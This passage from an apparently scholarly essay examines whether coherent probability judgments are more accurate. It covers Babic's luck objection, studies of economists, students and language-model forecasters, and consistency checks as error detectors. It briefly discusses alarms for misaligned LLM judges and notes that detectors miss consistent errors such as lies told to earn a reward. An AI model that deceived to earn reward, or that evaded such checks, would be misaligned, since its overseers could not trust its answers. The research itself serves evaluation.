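Konek says the man should move towards 0.2 and 0.8 instead, because he knows the chances. His wider objection is to Staffel's view that credences less exposed to Dutch books are more useful in practice. He thinks usefulness should be measured by how well credences guide choices, and that strictly proper scores can measure this too. He shows that if the scores for accuracy and for usefulness are similar enough, some way of approaching coherence is certain to improve both.

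The philosopher Boris Babic makes a different objection in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022). He argues against the idea that a person who is less incoherent than another is to that extent more rational. He thinks such a ranking shouldn't depend on luck, and he describes two people, A and B, for whom it does.

A and B each spread credence over the values between 0 and 1 of $\theta$, a coin's unknown chance of landing tails. To be coherent, each must have a total credence of 1. A's credence follows the curve $1/(1-\theta)$, whose total is infinite, and B's follows $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, whose total is $\pi$. They toss the coin once and update by multiplying their curves by $\theta$ if it lands tails and by $1-\theta$ if it lands heads.

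| | A's total | B's total | Less incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Infinite | 3.14 | B |
| After tails | Infinite | 1.57 | B |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 | A |

If the coin lands heads, A becomes perfectly coherent and overtakes B. Both have responded to the toss in the same way, so Babic thinks it would be wrong to change our minds about which of them is more rational.

The example depends on an unusual way of updating. A coherent person who learns something would normally multiply in this way and then rescale so that the total is 1 again. Babic leaves out the rescaling because it would remove the incoherence he wants to track. But without it, even a coherent person becomes incoherent. Someone who starts with the flat curve 1 has a total of one half after a single toss. Babic grants that the problem could arise for ordinary coherence too, but replies that it harms only those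 who rank people by degrees of incoherence, since everyone else can rescale.

That reply assumes the choice is between his rule and rescaling. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard rule for updating isn't defined for incoherent credences, and propose a condition on updating plans that applies whether or not a person starts out coherent. Until philosophers settle how incoherent people should learn, it is hard to know how much Babic's example shows. Even if the example succeeds, it counts only against ranking different people. A person who moves straight towards her own projection still becomes more accurate, however her credences change after her next coin toss.

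### The difficulty of checking for coherence

A person has to find her projection before she can move towards it, and in general this is very hard. Coherent credences come from distributing weight over the possible worlds, and each unrelated proposition doubles the number of worlds, so a hundred of them allow about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ worlds. Many cases have shortcuts, but probably not all do. Suppose that someone is certain of each item on a long list of complex statements. She is coherent only if all the statements can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, and computer scientists know of no method that solves it quickly in every case.

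If the statements can express enough mathematics, no computer can be fully coherent, however fast it is. The post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* explains that no computable function gives probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction. A program can at best use approximations that get closer to coherence as it proves more theorems.

Small checks are much easier, but they can miss an incoherence that involves many propositions. Suppose three candidates are standing for one post and a man gives each a 0.4 chance of getting it. Any two of these credences are coherent together, since they add up to 0.8. Only someone who checks all three will notice that they add up to 1.2.

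Williams asks what a person gains by repairing one incoherence when she is fairly sure others remain that she hasn't found. After the repair, some other set of credences will still dominate hers. He answers that she has removed at least one identifiable fault. He argues that anyone who holds a large set of credences is also committed to the smaller sets within it, so each of those should be free of this fault even if the whole isn't.

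The Brier score allows a simpler answer. It is an average over propositions, so if she moves a few credences to their own nearest coherent values and leaves the others alone, her overall score improves in every world. If the woman with the two wordings has 998 other credences, replacing her 0.6 and 0.3 with their average, 0.45, improves her mean score by 0.000045, however incoherent the others are. The change also brings her whole set of credences closer to coherence, because every coherent set gives the two wordings the same credence.

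## Whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate

The dominance theorem does not settle whether coherent forecasters are more accurate than incoherent ones. Researchers have studied this question in economists, students, election forecasters and language models.

If more coherent forecasters are also more accurate, incoherence may directly make forecasts less accurate, or something else, such as knowing the subject, may make the same forecasters both coherent and accurate. Kolodny could accept a correlation that came from such a common cause, so it matters how much of the correlation each explanation accounts for.

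### Economists and a cancer test

The best-known negative result comes from a conference of economists. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, interviewed 133 men at the American Economic Association's annual meeting about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. They told each man that about 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive, and that 2.5% have the cancer. They then asked how likely a man who tests positive is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to test positive. Either answer yields the probability that a man has cancer and tests positive, so a coherent person's answers satisfy

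$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{positive}) \times 0.05 = P(\text{positive} \mid \text{cancer}) \times 0.025$$

The first answer must therefore be half the second. The published estimates, 34% and 68%, pass this test, but so would 5% and 10%.

To measure accuracy, the interviewer also asked for an American man's lifetime chance of being diagnosed with prostate cancer (17.7% according to published figures) and of dying from it (2.8%). Among 125 men, the correlation between incoherence and inaccuracy was −0.042. The 24 men who were exactly coherent gave guesses that were off by a factor of about 3.5 on average, compared with about 2.5 for the others. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but comparing the most and least coherent quarters of the sample showed a clearer gap in the same direction.

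The result is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees better scores only on the questions whose answers are incoherent. Anyone who notices the rule can satisfy it by halving a number, so doing so is little evidence that they know how many Americans die of prostate cancer. The sample was also too small to rule out a weak correlation, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.13.

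The sceptical literature relies heavily on one study, *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), in which Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched for evidence that violating rules of coherence harms people. They use "coherence" broadly, to include rules about preferences, and most of their review concerns those rules. For example, of 1,036 articles on people who reverse their preferences, only four tested whether the reversals cost money, and in those four people quickly learned to avoid most of the losses. Arkes and his colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one was worth a closer look.

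However, they knew of only one study on accuracy, the PSA study. They describe its correlation as "precisely zero" and say that it scored the same answers for coherence and accuracy, but its main analysis used different answers for each. They rightly acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm is not evidence that it does none, since their review mostly shows how rarely anyone had looked for such harm.

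### Giving coherent people more weight

Some other psychologists also found no correlation between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023), point out a flaw in several of these early studies, which squared people's errors to score accuracy but averaged signed errors to score coherence. Someone whose probabilities added up to 1.2 on one topic and 0.8 on another would therefore have looked perfectly coherent. Later work found positive correlations. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, for instance, the most accurate 2% of forecasters were also more coherent than the rest.

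If coherence is a sign of accuracy, a group's forecast should improve when its more coherent members get more weight. To test this, researchers average people's projections, giving less weight to those whose original answers were further from their projections. Suppose one student is certain that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon and that Buzz Aldrin was not. Another gives 0.7 to Armstrong, 0.4 to Aldrin and 0.9 to "Armstrong or Aldrin". The second student's first two answers add up to 1.1 instead of 0.9, so his projection moves each of the three by about 0.07, to 0.63, 0.33 and 0.97. Under one common formula, he gets about a third of the first student's weight, and their combined probability for Armstrong is 0.91. An unweighted average of their projections would give 0.82.

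*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, by Karvetski and colleagues (2013), used questions of this kind. Fifty-eight psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. When Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the answers, weighting them by coherence cut the group's average error by as much as 21.4%.

This gain came from the information that a person's original incoherence gave about how much he knew. Dominance can't explain it, because both the weighted and the unweighted averages used projections, so both already included any benefit from becoming coherent.

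Two other results support the same conclusion. For 30 of the students, the researchers spread related statements far apart, with questions on every other topic in between. The other 28 judged them one after another. Weighting helped more when the statements were far apart. Students who see the statements together can make their numbers add up without knowing who landed on the Moon, but students who see them an hour apart will mostly be coherent only if they know the answer. Coherence on the other 59 topics was also a much poorer guide to a student's accuracy than coherence on the topic in question, which fits the PSA result.

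The 21.4% figure is a best case, however. It comes from the most favorable of many combinations of formula and group size, and the "groups" of up to 100 people were random draws, with repeats, from the same 30 students. It also measures error by plain distance, which, unlike the Brier score, can reward exaggerated confidence. This would have made heavy weighting look better, because it favored students who were coherent and certain. But Karvetski and colleagues had used the Brier score and also found that weighting by coherence helped.

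The largest test used forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election. Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, combined nearly half a million probabilities from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by coherence improved accuracy significantly over a method that adjusted the forecasts for coherence but weighted everyone equally, so the comparison again leaves out the gain from dominance. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, studied intelligence analysts, some of whom had trained in a standard method for weighing rival hypotheses. Collins and colleagues cite this study among those in which adjusting people's probabilities to make them coherent improved accuracy. That finding is less informative because the theorem guarantees some improvement whoever the analysts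 are.

Collins and colleagues also reanalyzed four experiments with 2,858 people, in which weighting cut errors by up to 38%. Participants read statistics about two species of turtle on a fictional island and worked out others from them. The correct answers followed from the given numbers by the probability laws, so being coherent with those numbers was nearly the same as being right. We can learn little about forecasting from this, because there the laws alone don't determine the answer.

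But the turtle experiments revealed a weakness of the method. Four participants answered 50% to everything, which happened to be coherent. They were wrong by about 25 percentage points on average, but the strictest formulas gave them as much weight as they gave people who had done the calculation. Karvetski and colleagues had met the same problem with negations, because a student who knows nothing can give 0.5 to both a statement and its negation. Their method worked better when they ignored that pair.

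### Consistency checks on model forecasts

Language models make it possible to run such tests on thousands of questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) began with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All had known answers but concerned events after the tested models' training data ended.

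GPT-4o turned these into sets of related questions, such as a question and its negation, or two events and their conjunction. For sets that combined two events, a model first rated how relevant the events were to each other, to avoid questions like whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40%. In a separate check, a model rejected sets in which the logical relation didn't hold. The researchers then put each question separately to forecasters based on eight models, with and without instructions to reason step by step.

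They measured incoherence mainly by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker who starts from the model's probabilities and moves the price as the trader buys. A set of forecasts failed if it was at least as incoherent as giving a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. Failures were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites.

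The table shows the correlation between the average profit on some of the ten checks and the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster could pass the check by answering 50% to every question.

| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | Does 50% always pass? |
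|---|---|---|---|
| A; B if A happens; both | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| A; B without A; A or B | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| A; B; both | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| A question and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| A; B; A or B | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

Paleka and colleagues also used a statistical measure of incoherence, which gave higher correlations for the ten checks combined, 0.85 and 0.66. Among their correlations for single checks, only the 0.92 in the first row exceeds 0.9. The plots show 14 forecasters for the site questions and 12 for the news questions, and several of these are the same model with a different prompt. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to be clearly different from zero. The negative values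 may well be noise, and picking out the highest of so many correlations exaggerates how good the best check is.

Still, the last column suggests why some checks are more informative than others. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation check, as the uninformed students did, but fails the check in the first row, because the probability of both events should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails all have correlations above 0.6, and none of the other seven does. A check may work better when an ignorant forecaster can't pass it by always answering 50%, but this is only a plausible guess, because the pattern is much weaker for questions from the forecasting sites.

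Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more coherent would also make them more accurate, which a correlation alone can't show. Their program took a question, generated a related one such as its negation, asked the model both, adjusted the two answers until they were coherent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. They also applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more coherent on other checks.

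This is consistent with the dominance theorem, because the theorem guarantees a gain only on the whole set of questions, and the program returned one answer from each set. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The program returns 0.5 for the event. If the event happens, the squared error on that answer rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The error on the negation falls by more, from 0.36 to 0.25, but the original question was only about the event. If models answer negated or reworded questions less accurately than the originals, averaging the two answers could even make the answer to the original worse.

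The program also wasn't always coherent by its own standard. It averages the model's forecast for each question with its forecast for a new rewording. If the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, the program returns about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase.

### Fifteen models and the next day's stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested newer models on a narrower task. They took 100 stock-days, each one stock on one date, between August and December 2025. For each, they showed a model the previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with edges at −1, 0 and 1, and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges except none and all four. This gave 14 events: the four single ranges, their complements and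 the six pairs.

Because the 14 questions cover every combination, this test catches any incoherence in the model's view of the four ranges. If $b_i$ is the stake on event $i$ (negative for a bet against it), $p_i$ is the model's probability, and $v_i$ is 1 if the event happens in world $v$ and 0 if not, the arbitrage profit for total stakes of at most 1 is

$$\max_{\sum |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_{v}\; \sum_i b_i\,(v_i - p_i)$$

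The model that gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined, shows how this works. A bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611. She sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, one of her narrow tickets pays a third, which she owes on the wide one. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way she keeps the difference of 0.0111.

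Across the 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by profit and by Brier score were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order. The ranking by Brier score is less certain, because Andrews and Sarkar could tell apart only 32 of the 105 pairs of models by Brier score, compared with 101 by profit.

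Some of these models may have learned the outcomes in training, because their training data extend past the dates in the sample. That could create a correlation by itself, since a model that remembered every return would be perfectly coherent and perfectly accurate. Memorization probably isn't the main explanation, though. If returns followed a normal distribution with the standard deviation in the prompt, a forecaster who stated the normal probabilities would expect a Brier score of about 0.205. The best model scored 0.197, which is only slightly better and suggests that it remembered few outcomes. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, was also released before the first date in the sample.

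Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes forecasts incoherent. Small changes to the prompt mattered far more than randomness, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions. They added notes from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a mention of having had coffee that morning. Most of these notes significantly increased the profit, in the worst cases about tenfold. The two most harmful were an uninformed guess of 70% and an expression of optimism. The guess probably pulls every answer towards 70%, including those for an event and its complement, which can't both be that probable.

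Relevant information could also increase incoherence. Naming the company raised it a little, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot, though a headline might make forecasts more accurate. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also produced more incoherence. Part of that increase is automatic, because adding events can never lower the profit. But incoherence still increased when Andrews and Sarkar held the number of events fixed and varied only how tightly the probability laws linked them.

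Putting all 14 questions in a single prompt almost eliminated incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding to four decimal places would produce. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently make its answers fit together when it sees all the questions, much like the students who judged related statements in a row. If the model resembles the students in this respect too, coherence under these conditions is weaker evidence of what a forecaster knows.

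### How much of the correlation can dominance explain?

Andrews and Sarkar don't calculate how much accuracy the models lost through incoherence itself, but their measure makes a rough answer possible. They prove that the arbitrage profit, $\varepsilon$, is also a distance. Some coherent set of probabilities lies within $\varepsilon$ of every number the model stated, and none lies closer than that on all of them. Moving to the first of these sets would change each of the $n$ probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$, so the mean squared distance to the projection is at most $\varepsilon^2$. The projection must also change at least one probability by $\varepsilon$ or more. The guaranteed gain in the Brier score therefore satisfies

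$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{guaranteed gain} \;\le\; \varepsilon^2$$

For 14 events, this gives:

| Arbitrage profit | Guaranteed gain, at least | Guaranteed gain, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0000003 | 0.000004 |
| 0.01 | 0.000007 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

The best and worst Brier scores differ by 0.019, so neighboring models in the ranking are about 0.0014 apart on average. A model with a profit of 0.002 on a stock-day could improve its score there by at most 0.000004 by becoming coherent, which is several hundred times too little to move it up a place. GPT-OSS-120B reached a profit of 0.01 on only six of the 100 stock-days, and at that profit the improvement is at most 0.0001. To improve by 0.0014, a model would need a profit of at least 0.037.

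By contrast, the least coherent model's average profit of 0.199 implies an average gain of at least about 0.003, which is 15% of the range of Brier scores across the models. The true gain could be several times larger. Dominance may therefore explain a good part of why the most incoherent models were inaccurate. But it can't explain any correlation between coherence and accuracy among the nearly coherent models, and the rank correlation of 0.91 over all 15 models doesn't show how strong the correlation was within that group.

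Incoherence was often worse on the questions that Paleka and colleagues used. They measure profit differently, and for an event and its negation, the guaranteed gain in accuracy from becoming coherent is at most a quarter of that profit. The average profit against o1-mini on such pairs was 0.07 for the site questions, so becoming coherent could have guaranteed it a gain of up to 0.0175. Brier scores on those questions ran from about 0.17 to 0.23, so a gain of that size could be worthwhile, though only for someone who cares about the answers to both questions in each pair.

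### General ability and other common causes

Paleka and colleagues accept that part of their correlation arises because better models are better at everything, including forecasting and keeping their answers coherent. For comparison, they correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions, somewhat lower than for the ten checks combined. With so few forecasters, the difference could be chance, and MMLU is only one rough measure of ability.

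The stock experiment gives a better reason to doubt that general ability is the whole explanation. The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025. If coherence simply followed ability, it should have ranked below Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and generally much stronger. But Andrews and Sarkar ran every model with its provider's default reasoning settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasoned before answering.

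A narrower common cause fits the stock task well, namely whether a model works out how often returns fall in each range and uses those figures consistently. A model that does this will be coherent and about as accurate as any, because stating ordinary frequencies already earns a score close to the best model's. Guessing each answer separately will make a model worse on both counts. In the extreme case, answering 50% to all 14 questions gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an arbitrage profit of 0.25, both worse than the results of any of the 15 models.

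The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Incoherence fell when Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the frequencies for the past 60 days. But incoherence rose sharply when they told the model to count the frequencies itself and then use its judgment, perhaps because the model adjusted them differently for each question. If the explanation is right, the correlation should be weaker for elections or wars, where good forecasters know things that past frequencies don't reflect.

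The studies of students and voters suggest replacing each model's probabilities with their coherent projection, then checking whether the models that had been more incoherent are still less accurate. Any remaining difference would have to come from what the models know or how they use it, because their probabilities would all be coherent.

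## What consistency checks show about a model's errors

A correlation between coherence and accuracy across forecasters can help someone choose a model, but after that they mostly want to know whether a particular answer is right. Fluri and colleagues designed their consistency checks for answers that nobody can verify. They adapted the idea from a software testing method called *metamorphic testing*. For example, a programmer who doesn't know what a search tool should return can still spot a bug if adding a filter produces more results.

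### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

The first tests used chess, where engines already played far better than any person. Nobody can easily check an engine's rating of a difficult position, but even a beginner knows that rotating the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. The engine Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Across 200,000 random positions of this kind, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. A program that searched for large failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so finding none in a random sample is weak evidence that an engine has no such faults.

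Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting and scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of cases that scored above 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A question and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Several wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

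Randomness wasn't the main cause of the large inconsistencies. Asking the models exactly the same question four times produced less than a fifth as many of them as rewording the question did. When GPT-4 was told to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together, its negation failures fell to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose to 17.3%. A model that does well on one check may therefore do badly on another.

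Their legal tests used the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and versions altered to make each record better or worse. In 78 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. In each case, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong, whatever one thinks about bail.

These language models are long outdated, and GPT-4 already did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on everything except Bayes' rule. But later models have also failed such checks. The model o1-mini failed on negated forecasts, and the current models that Potash tested failed by smaller margins.

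### What a contradiction proves

If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in one session and Sydney in another, at least one answer is false. Suppose a model has given 100 answers, and someone finds 12 contradictory pairs with no answer in common. Each pair contains at least one error, so at least 12 answers are wrong and at most 88% are right. If the same answer appeared in all 12 pairs, it could be the only error. In general, the minimum number of errors is the smallest number of answers the model would have to withdraw to remove every contradiction.

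If a model answers $k$ wordings of one question, and its most common answer appears $m$ times, at least $k - m$ of its answers are wrong. For example, a model that is asked for Australia's capital in six wordings and answers Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne twice each has made at least four errors. But the true number of errors can be much higher than this minimum. If the model answers Sydney five times and Canberra once, the minimum is one error and the true number is five.

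The same reasoning applies when one model checks another. Companies and researchers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, and then need some way to grade the judges. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, proposed using their disagreements. If the grades are simply "right" or "wrong", exactly one of two judges is mistaken whenever they disagree. Two judges who disagree on $d$ of $n$ answers therefore make at least $d$ mistakes between them, so their average accuracy is at most

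$$1 - \frac{d}{2n}$$

If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 answers, their average accuracy is at most 85%. Anyone who requires 90% from both then knows that at least one has fallen short, even without the correct grades. This check never raises a false alarm, but it may fail to detect a problem when both judges are terrible. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that complete agreement rules nothing out. Two judges who agree on all 100 answers could both be right every time or wrong every time.

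These minimums assume that each question has a right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that people who compared chatbots' replies for a well-known benchmark agreed about 80% of the time. If one verdict on each pair of replies was correct, the average accuracy of two such people was at most 90%. But if the choice was a matter of taste, perhaps nobody made a mistake. Checks on reworded questions also assume that the wordings mean the same thing. Fluri and colleagues checked their rewordings by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some that changed the meaning.

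For probabilities, the equivalent is a minimum amount of avoidable inaccuracy, which is the improvement guaranteed by moving to the projection. If a model's probabilities for an event and its negation sum to $1 + v$ or $1 - v$, this improvement is $v^2/4$ in the Brier score. In the negation test, the average $v$ was 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Moving to the projection would therefore have improved GPT-4's Brier score by at least 0.0025 on average, and GPT-3.5-turbo's by at least 0.029. The inaccuracy left after this improvement could be large or small.

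When a model passes every check, both minimums are zero. The minimum is zero errors whether the model always names Sydney or always names Canberra as Australia's capital. Passing therefore doesn't prove by itself that a model's answers are correct, and Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting future models completely just because they pass simple checks.

### When passing a check is evidence

A pass can still make an answer more likely to be right. How much more depends on how often right and wrong answers pass. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, that right answers pass a check 95% of the time, and that wrong ones pass 60% of the time. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

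| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Share that are right | 86% | 33% | 80% |

The figure for a pass comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.76}{0.88} \approx 0.86$$

A failure changes the probability much more than a pass does, because most answers pass, including most wrong ones. The odds that an answer is right start at 4 to 1. A pass multiplies them by 95/60, or about 1.6, while a failure divides them by 8. If wrong answers also passed 95% of the time, the check would be useless, because the probability would stay at 80% whether an answer passed or failed. If wrong answers passed more often than right ones, a pass would make an answer less likely to be right.

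Passing many checks is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If each pass multiplied the odds by 1.6, ten passes would make an answer 99.7% likely to be right. But this assumes that a wrong answer that has passed nine checks is no more likely than any other wrong answer to pass the tenth. Suppose instead that the model gives 100 of the 200 wrong answers however the question is worded. Even if further checks caught all the other errors and never failed a right answer, 800 right answers and 100 wrong ones would pass, so passing every check would make an answer at most 89% likely to be right.

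### How well stable answers indicate correct ones

Using Bayes' rule on a real model requires measuring how often its right and wrong answers pass the check, on questions with known answers. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, did something similar for 16 models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, before a question about an EP that the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that artists can release EPs in any year of their career. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, then measured how much the distribution of answers differed.

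The paper reports AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer looks more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table compares the paper's method with two older ones, which check whether answers agree when the question is repeated or reworded.

| Benchmark | Added context | Repeated question | Reworded question |
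|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| FActScore (facts in longer texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

The invented check in the Bayes example would score 0.675, between the last two rows. The models' stated confidence was nearly useless, with scores between 0.49 and 0.54.

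Stability is thus a good sign of a right answer in arithmetic but a poor one in statistics. This may be partly because both of the lowest rows come from multiple-choice tests. With only a few options, a model can easily choose the same wrong one twice, whereas two unsupported guesses at the name of an EP will rarely match. The measure also compares distributions, so a model that guessed at random with and without the added sentence could score as perfectly stable. Wu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that models share firm misconceptions about statistics. They found a cluster of statistics questions on which the 16 models, on average, gave stable answers that were usually wrong.

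Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. They filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning, and human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the rest and accepted 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark. They also set the models to choose their most likely output each time, to remove random variation. Rewording usually changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade for the rewordings. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% by either grade on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its grades changed on 23.1% of the questions, but the gains and losses canceled out. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-4.1's grades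 changed less often, on 3.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 13.9% of the questions in SimpleQA.

Faghih and colleagues also report how often grades varied between wordings, separately for questions that a model got right and wrong in their original form. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the probability that GPT-4.1's original answer was right:

| Benchmark | Before checking | If every wording gets the same grade | If grades vary |
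|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 84% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | 38% | 41% | 33% |
| GSM8K | 94% | 95% | 92% |

The TruthfulQA row looks much like the invented example, but in the other two rows the check makes little difference. These results probably understate what a real check could do. If the model names one wrong EP and then another, both answers get the same grade and count here as stable, although comparing them would reveal a contradiction.

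Models that answer more consistently can be less accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in six wordings. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), those that more often gave the same answer to all six wordings tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of +0.79.

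Lunardi and colleagues suggest that some small models barely understand the questions and repeat one answer regardless, but say that this doesn't explain why the most consistent ones are wrong more often. A possible explanation is that some models choose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent and right about a quarter of the time. Six of the models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, as they would if they did this. A small model that makes some use of the question will be more accurate but will sometimes change its answer when the wording changes.

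Part of the positive correlation among larger models follows from arithmetic. Right answers to the same question always agree, so a very accurate model can't be very inconsistent. A model that is 94% accurate on each of six wordings must be right on all six for at least 64% of the questions.

### Errors that survive every wording

A consistency check detects an error only if it changes the model's answer. It can catch guesses, because a model that has learned nothing about a singer's EPs may name a different title each time the question is reworded. But if Sydney was often called the capital of Australia in a model's training data, the model may have learned a firm link between the two and give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

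Researchers knew about this limit when they developed methods based on repeated sampling. The best known is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They asked a model the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They then calculated the entropy, which is zero if all the answers mean the same and grows as they spread over more meanings. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Farquhar and colleagues aimed it only at arbitrary errors, and said it does not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions from its training data or lies told to earn a reward.

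In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each model's most likely answer and 15 random samples, and counted a wrong answer as *self-consistent* if all 16 meant the same thing. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting wrong answers that varied between samples, but only 0.46 at detecting self-consistent ones. The second score is below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy. A right answer can at best match that, and any right answer that varies between samples has higher entropy.

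The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while the number of other errors fell sharply. If this continues, consistency checks will become less useful as models improve. In the Bayes example, 120 of the 200 wrong answers passed and 80 failed. Suppose a better model still makes the 120 errors that passed but only 20 of the 80 that failed, and its right answers still pass 95% of the time. Then 86% of all its answers are right, compared with 87% of those that pass. Most of the answers that fail (68%) are right.

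Wu and colleagues found the opposite trend. In two model families, stability under added context became a better sign of a right answer as the models grew. Both findings could be correct. Small models often change their answers even when they are right, so a check becomes more useful as models grow and their right answers become more stable. The stable errors that Tan and colleagues describe become the main problem only once most of the unstable errors are gone.

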